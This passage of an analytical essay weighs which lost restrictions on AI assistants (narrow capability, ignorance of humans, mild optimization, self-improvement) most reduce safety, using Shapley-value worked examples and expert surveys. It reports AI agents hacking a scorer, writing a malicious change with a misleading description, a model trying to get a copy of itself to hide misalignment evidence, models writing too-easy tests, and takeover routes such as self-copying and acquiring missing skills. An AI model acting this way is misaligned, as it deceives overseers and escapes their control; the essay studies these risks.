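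The same argument makes good results harder to trust. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Astra's 0% in OpenAI's test could therefore mean that the problem is smaller or that it is better hidden. Outsiders would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems to tell which. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication, and METR advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

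### Milder ways to train

Developers could restore some of the lost restriction by optimizing less. The simplest way is to train lightly, then sample several answers and pick the best (best-of-n sampling), but stop sampling before quality begins to fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proposes ways of finding that point. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps best-of-n sampling but makes the selection more pessimistic. It adapts a technique for encouraging exploration to discourage the selection of unfamiliar answers, whose scores are the least trustworthy. Averaging the scores of several reward models, an older approach, reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

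Mild optimization takes little computation only if the base model is already fairly good at the task. Suppose the model succeeds 5% of the time and a reliable check can recognize success. Taking 45 samples then gives about a 90% chance of a correct answer and multiplies the chance of a disaster by at most 45. If the model succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, the same 90% chance takes about 23,000 samples, which requires an enormous amount of computation. A disaster with a one-in-a-million chance per sample could then happen up to 2.3% of the time. Reinforcement learning is most valuable to developers on hard tasks like these, so this is where they would give up the most by avoiding it.

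Cohen and colleagues suggest changing the penalty so that it compares the system with a pessimistic base model. This model would consider several plausible accounts of how the trusted humans behave and give each action the lowest probability that any account assigns. If at least one account correctly rules out something the humans would never do, the trained system could not do it either. When the accounts differ too much, the system would ask a person for help. In theory these requests become rarer over time, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

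Google DeepMind's MONA, published in January 2025, is a reinforcement learning method that rewards each step of a run only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgment of how useful the step is likely to be. Ordinary training instead rewards every step for how the run ends, so a model can learn to do something odd early on because it leads to a higher reward at the end. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests so easy that the program could not fail them. Under MONA it did not, because easy tests earned no approval from the overseer when the model wrote them.

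MONA could have helped with behavior like that of the Hugging Face agents, whose projects took many steps and brought reward only at the end. An overseer would hardly have approved of the first attempt to deceive the scorer. But MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as copying an answer left in view. It also gives up good plans whose value the overseer can't see in advance, and judging every step in a run of hundreds would be expensive. DeepMind tested it only in small, simple settings, so it's unclear how much ability a frontier assistant would lose.

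MONA also relies more on approval, so it is open to Garrabrant's objection that grading how a system works teaches the system what its graders like. A developer who used MONA to make optimization milder might therefore strengthen the human modeling that the behaviorist genie was supposed to avoid.

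## What decides the ranking: a worked comparison and the points in dispute

The attack on Hugging Face took both broad capability and strong optimization. It would not have happened if the agent had known nothing about network security, however hard it pursued its test score, or if it had been a skilled hacker but stopped once it had the flag. One could therefore blame either lost restriction for the whole attack. Many of the worst harms people expect from AI also require both, so the ranking depends partly on how one divides responsibility for those harms between the two restrictions.

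### What the Hugging Face attack needed

It is less clear whether the attack also needed human modeling. The agents wanted to fool a judge, but the judge was a program, and they got their ideas about it from a research paper. Greenblatt's summary of the investigation by METR and Redwood Research reports that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. One of the most serious exceptions was an agent that wrote a malicious software change and gave it a misleading description. A reader commenting on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the investigators in Planned Obsolescence, suggests that a system that tries very hard to finish its task may find it useful to communicate, hide information and influence whoever evaluates it.

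But the agents also had to organize one another. Some recruited "sacrificial" agents, which ended their own runs so that the others could learn how the scorer reacted. Yudkowsky wanted the behaviorist genie to avoid detailed models of AI minds as well as human ones, so it might have been bad at organizing other agents. Human modeling probably made the attack easier, though the agents might have managed without it.

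The attack is also better evidence of the gross loss of safety than of the net loss after safeguards, because the agents were "operating under reduced safeguards", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### Dividing a joint harm

So far, we have measured the safety lost by dropping a restriction by comparing today's assistant with one that still has that restriction. When a harm depends on dropping several restrictions, this method counts the same damage more than once. Suppose a misaligned takeover, in which an AI with unintended goals seizes power from people, can happen only if developers have dropped all three restrictions. Keeping any one of them would prevent it, so we would blame each dropped restriction for the whole takeover.

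The Shapley value avoids this. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the members of a group. To apply it here, we can imagine dropping the restrictions one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much harm each adds. A restriction's share of the harm is the average amount it adds across all the orders.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Technical misuse, such as hacking or making a weapon, causes 1 unit of expected harm and needs only broad capability. Manipulation causes 0.2 units and needs only human modeling. Misaligned takeover causes 3 units and needs all three.

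| Order in which developers drop the limits | Harm added by capability | Harm added by human modeling | Harm added by optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, modeling, optimization | 1 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Capability, optimization, modeling | 1 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Modeling, capability, optimization | 1 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Modeling, optimization, capability | 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Optimization, capability, modeling | 1 | 3.2 | 0 |
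| Optimization, modeling, capability | 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **2** | **1.2** | **1** |

The takeover becomes possible only once all the restrictions are dropped. Each restriction is dropped last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the takeover's 3 units of harm. The shares add up to the total harm of 4.2.

Splitting the blame equally is a convention, but the alternatives are worse. Pretraining removed the limits on capability and human modeling first, and intensive reinforcement learning came years later. If we assigned blame by that order alone, we would attribute the entire takeover to optimization just because it came last.

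In this example, capability leads human modeling by 0.8, which is the value for technical misuse minus the value for manipulation. That lead is the same whether the takeover is rated at 3 units or 3,000, because all three restrictions share the takeover equally. So even a strong fear of a takeover is not enough to justify the misalignment ranking without a reason to think that narrow capability would have failed to prevent it.

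### A system that acquires the missing skills

One possible reason is that a strongly optimized system might learn whatever its developers left out. Extra ability helps with nearly any goal, as Yudkowsky pointed out, so a system that pushes hard towards a goal has an incentive to gain more ability. If it lacked hacking skills, it might practice on free software or download another model that had them.

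Takeover would then need only human modeling and strong optimization, which would get 1.5 units each. Capability's share would fall to 1, while human modeling's would rise to 1.7 and optimization's to 1.5. This would reverse the ranking, even though the harms would stay the same size.

The size of the takeover now matters. If it causes *T* units of harm, the shares are:

*Capability = 1*

*Human modeling = 0.2 + T/2*

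*Optimization = T/2*

Human modeling ranks above capability when 0.2 + *T*/2 is greater than 1, which means *T* is above 1.6. Optimization ranks above capability when *T* is above 2.

But if a system can teach itself hacking, perhaps it can teach itself psychology too. Rohin Shah made roughly this argument in 2021, when he doubted that a system much smarter than people would stay ignorant of them for long. If he is right, a system needs only strong optimization to take over, because it will acquire everything else.

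| What a takeover needs | Capability | Human modeling | Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Human modeling and optimization | 1 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Optimization alone | 1 | 0.2 | 3 |

So someone who ranks human modeling first because of takeover has to explain why a system could acquire technical skills but not an understanding of people. One possible answer is that a system can test an attack on a copy of a program thousands of times unnoticed, but it has to practice manipulation on people, who may notice. It is unclear how much this would slow the system down, since books already contain a great deal of human psychology.

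Most people will be unsure whether a system could acquire the missing technical skills, but they can multiply the takeover's size by the chance that it could. Human modeling ranks above capability when the result is above 1.6, and optimization does when it is above 2. For a takeover of 3 units, the chance must exceed 53% for human modeling and 67% for optimization. At 30 units, about 5% and 7% would be enough.

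### Whether narrowness would hold

So it matters a great deal whether developers can keep dangerous skills out of a capable system. Filtering looks more promising for biology than for hacking. A takeover would probably involve hacking, since a misaligned AI would have reason to copy itself or gain control of more computers. Evidence that filtering can protect against biological misuse is therefore only weak evidence that it could prevent a takeover.

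For present systems, though, the version that needs all three is probably closer to the truth. METR thinks limited ability is the main thing preventing a loss of control over current models. The Hugging Face agents could not have attacked anything without prior knowledge of networks. The argument that a system would acquire its missing skills is more convincing for future systems that learn much faster, which are the kind Yudkowsky had in mind.

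People also disagree about which skills an AI would need to take over. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks AI could cause "complete chaos just by talking to people", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. If so, a system without virology or hacking skills could still be extremely dangerous, and human modeling should rank high. But Hinton also mentions AI-designed viruses and devastating cyberattacks, which would need broad capability. An AI that could take over by any of several routes is hard to stop by closing one of them, so each restriction alone would prevent less harm than the first version suggests.

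### How takeover compares with misuse

If narrowness would not hold, the ranking depends on how much harm to expect from takeover and from misuse. The most useful figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi survey of 272 experts. In a Delphi survey, people answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, defined, for example, as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

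The experts' average estimate for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks was 21% if companies and governments took no new precautions (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%). Under the same condition, the estimate for AI pursuing its own goals against people's wishes was about 17%, calculated from the 8-point fall to 9% that they expected from new precautions.

If the two kinds of catastrophe are equally severe and misuse counts as 1 unit, misalignment counts as 17 ÷ 21, or about 0.8. That is well below 1.6, so capability would rank first even if a system could acquire its missing skills. But human modeling would overtake capability if a misalignment catastrophe were only about twice as severe as a misuse catastrophe, and optimization would overtake it at about two and a half times.

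The experts' definition of catastrophe doesn't capture this difference, since it puts a million deaths in the same class as human extinction. It also covers misalignment catastrophes much milder than a takeover. One expert thought that failures spread across many agents could add up to billions in losses without any single disaster. Suppose only one in a hundred misalignment catastrophes is a takeover, but a takeover is a thousand times as severe as the average misuse catastrophe. The takeovers alone then count as 0.8 × 1,000 ÷ 100, or about 8 units. But an engineered plague could also kill billions, which would raise the figure for misuse. The comparison therefore depends mostly on the probability of the worst outcomes, for which there is the least evidence.

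The 21% and 17% figures are not very reliable. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate only the dangers they knew about, so the two figures come from somewhat different groups. Eighty-four experts said they knew about weapons and cyberattacks, and 125 said they knew about AI pursuing its own goals. People who specialize in a danger may also be unusually worried about it. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths instead of one million gave estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The survey also ended in November 2025, before the incidents at Hugging Face and elsewhere that might have raised the figure for misalignment.

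Other surveys mainly show that the ranking depends on who is asked. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* found that national security professionals ranked misuse by adversaries as the most important threat to the United States. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* and found that many saw misaligned takeover as the main threat, though more disagreed than he had expected. Among the researchers in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, 11% were most worried about malicious use and 10% about misuse, while only 3% chose an out-of-control AI that threatens human existence. But asking people for their main worry may understate the expected harm from takeover, since someone who thinks takeover is unlikely but terrible could easily name something else.

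The most widely quoted figure doesn't help with the ranking because it doesn't separate misuse from misalignment. AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers in December 2024 how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% the year before, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. The question covered every way AI could cause such an outcome, including both a terrorist's AI-designed plague and an AI takeover.

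Some people have become much more worried about misalignment. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano also doubted that keeping an AI ignorant of people would make it much safer. So someone can consider takeover a serious danger and still think that losing the limit on human modeling reduced safety only a little.

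### Which harms the safeguards reduce

A safeguard changes the ranking only if it reduces some harms more than others. If safeguards halved misuse, manipulation and takeover alike, every share would halve and the order would stay the same.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's influenza scenario, safeguards removed about nine-tenths of the added risk. Suppose they also removed nine-tenths of all technical misuse in the example but did nothing about manipulation or takeover. If a takeover needs all three lost restrictions, capability's share falls from 2 to 1.1, below human modeling's 1.2. Human modeling ranks first once safeguards stop more than 80% of technical misuse. It can therefore rank first on net safety loss even if narrow capability would have prevented a takeover.

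That result depends on applying a forecast about biology to hacking, where safeguards have a worse record. Suppose half the misuse is biological and half is hacking, and safeguards stop 90% of the biological misuse but only 50% of the hacking. Then 0.3 units of misuse remain, and capability has a share of 1.3, which keeps it just ahead.

Saeri and colleagues' experts expected safeguards to reduce the two risks more evenly. They thought practical, cost-effective precautions would lower the chance of catastrophe from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks (a 43% reduction) and from about 17% to 9% for misalignment (a 47% reduction), which would leave the ranking almost unchanged. However, each expert may have imagined a different set of precautions. The higher figures also assume that existing safeguards remain in place, so the 21% is closer to the risk that remains with safeguards than to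 the risk without any.

Safeguards against misalignment are more disputed. Garrabrant doubted that overseers could detect manipulation, though later experiments have been a little more encouraging. Several of the Delphi experts also thought practical precautions would not do enough about misalignment, and one complained that "we have no unified theory" of how an AI's goals emerge. If they are right, safeguards will reduce the weight of takeover less than that of misuse, and the net ranking will move towards human modeling and optimization.

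### Yudkowsky, Drexler and Bengio

Some of the best-known people who worry about misalignment rank the restrictions in an unexpected way. Yudkowsky wanted narrow capability mainly as protection against misalignment. He described limitation as a precaution that an agent would want to build into an assistant whose goals it could not get exactly right. On this view, an AI with somewhat wrong goals is less dangerous if it can do less, so a takeover requires broad capability as well as wrong goals.

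But he also doubted that narrowness would be easy to build in or maintain. Those two beliefs have opposite effects on the ranking. Losing narrowness greatly reduces safety if it works, but if it would have failed anyway, giving it up added little risk of takeover.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed even narrower systems. He suggested that people could get the benefits of highly advanced AI from a large collection of services, each with a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. No single agent would need to have every ability or to pursue its own goals across the whole system. The collection could include services that develop new services.

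Drexler meant narrowness to guard against misalignment, and his proposal would do less about misuse. In the worked example, it could prevent the takeover because no single service would combine everything a takeover needs. But a terrorist could still use the virology service, so most of the risk from technical misuse would remain unless someone controlled access to it.

Narrow services could also optimize too hard. One expert in Saeri and colleagues' survey expected a growing number of narrow agents that each maximize something like profit or user engagement, causing many smaller misalignments. Commercial developers have mostly moved towards one general assistant instead. But an assistant that hands parts of a job to specialized agents looks a little like Drexler's collection of services with a general agent in charge.

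Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who chairs the International AI Safety Report, drops the opposite restriction. In 2025 he and several colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would form theories about the world from data and answer questions with probabilities. It could know as much about viruses and people as any assistant, but would have no goals of its own and take no actions. They also suggested using it as a guardrail that estimates the chance that another AI system's proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if that chance is too high.

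Giving up goals is stricter than mild optimization, since a mild optimizer still has goals but pursues them less hard. It fits Bengio's main worry, which International Business Times describes as systems that act instead of just answering. Giving up goals would prevent the takeover in all three versions of the example, because each depends on strong optimization. Narrow capability would prevent it in only one, and limits on human modeling in two. Someone who doesn't know which version is right therefore has a good reason to restore mild optimization first.

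A Scientist AI would still allow technical misuse, because a knowledgeable system that answers questions can help people make weapons. In March 2026, Bengio told Canada's House of Commons that developers should not release models that people could use against others or that might escape control, according to International Business Times. Users could also turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and automatically carrying out the answers. Developers would therefore need to control access to it, as they do with general assistants.

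### Self-improvement as a rival for first place

Arbital's restriction to a known-algorithm, non-self-improving agent could matter more than the other three restrictions. Neural networks already fail the known-algorithm condition, because nobody fully understands what training has put into them. It is less clear whether they count as self-improving. Claude does a growing part of the research that produces the next Claude, though it does not rewrite its own weights while it works.

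Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. Even if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, so the trend is more worrying than the present level.

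Adding self-improvement to the worked example as a fourth restriction doesn't automatically put it first. If a takeover needs all four restrictions dropped, each gets 0.75 of the 3 units. Capability then has 1.75, human modeling 0.95, and optimization and self-improvement 0.75 each. But if a strong optimizer can acquire the technical skills and understanding of people it lacks by improving itself, a takeover needs only optimization and self-improvement, and they tie for first with 1.5 each. If self-improvement can also turn a mild optimizer into a strong one, it gets all 3 units.

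Yudkowsky seems to hold something close to this last view. According to International Business Times, his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that the goals developers specify in training will stop mattering once a system can rewrite itself. An AI that started with mild goals might not keep them.

Many researchers share the concern about self-improvement, though not always for the same reason. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The dangers interviewees raised most often were the concentration of power and rapid progress out of public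 view. A company or government that used such progress to seize power would be misusing AI, even if the AI did exactly what it was told.

Self-improvement is also hard to separate from the original three restrictions. AI research is a skill, and the assistant leading a quarter of Anthropic's research could not do so if it were unable to write programs or run experiments. Part of the safety lost by dropping the limit on self-improvement therefore comes from dropping the restriction to narrow capability. Some may also come from dropping the limit on human modeling, since an AI that was bad at understanding minds would, according to Arbital, probably find it harder to improve its own.

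This gives people who fear a takeover another reason to rank narrow capability first, this time to limit models' skill at AI research rather than at virology or hacking. But AI research, like hacking, depends heavily on programming, which developers are reluctant to leave out of their models. They would also lose the help that AI now gives them in building the next model.
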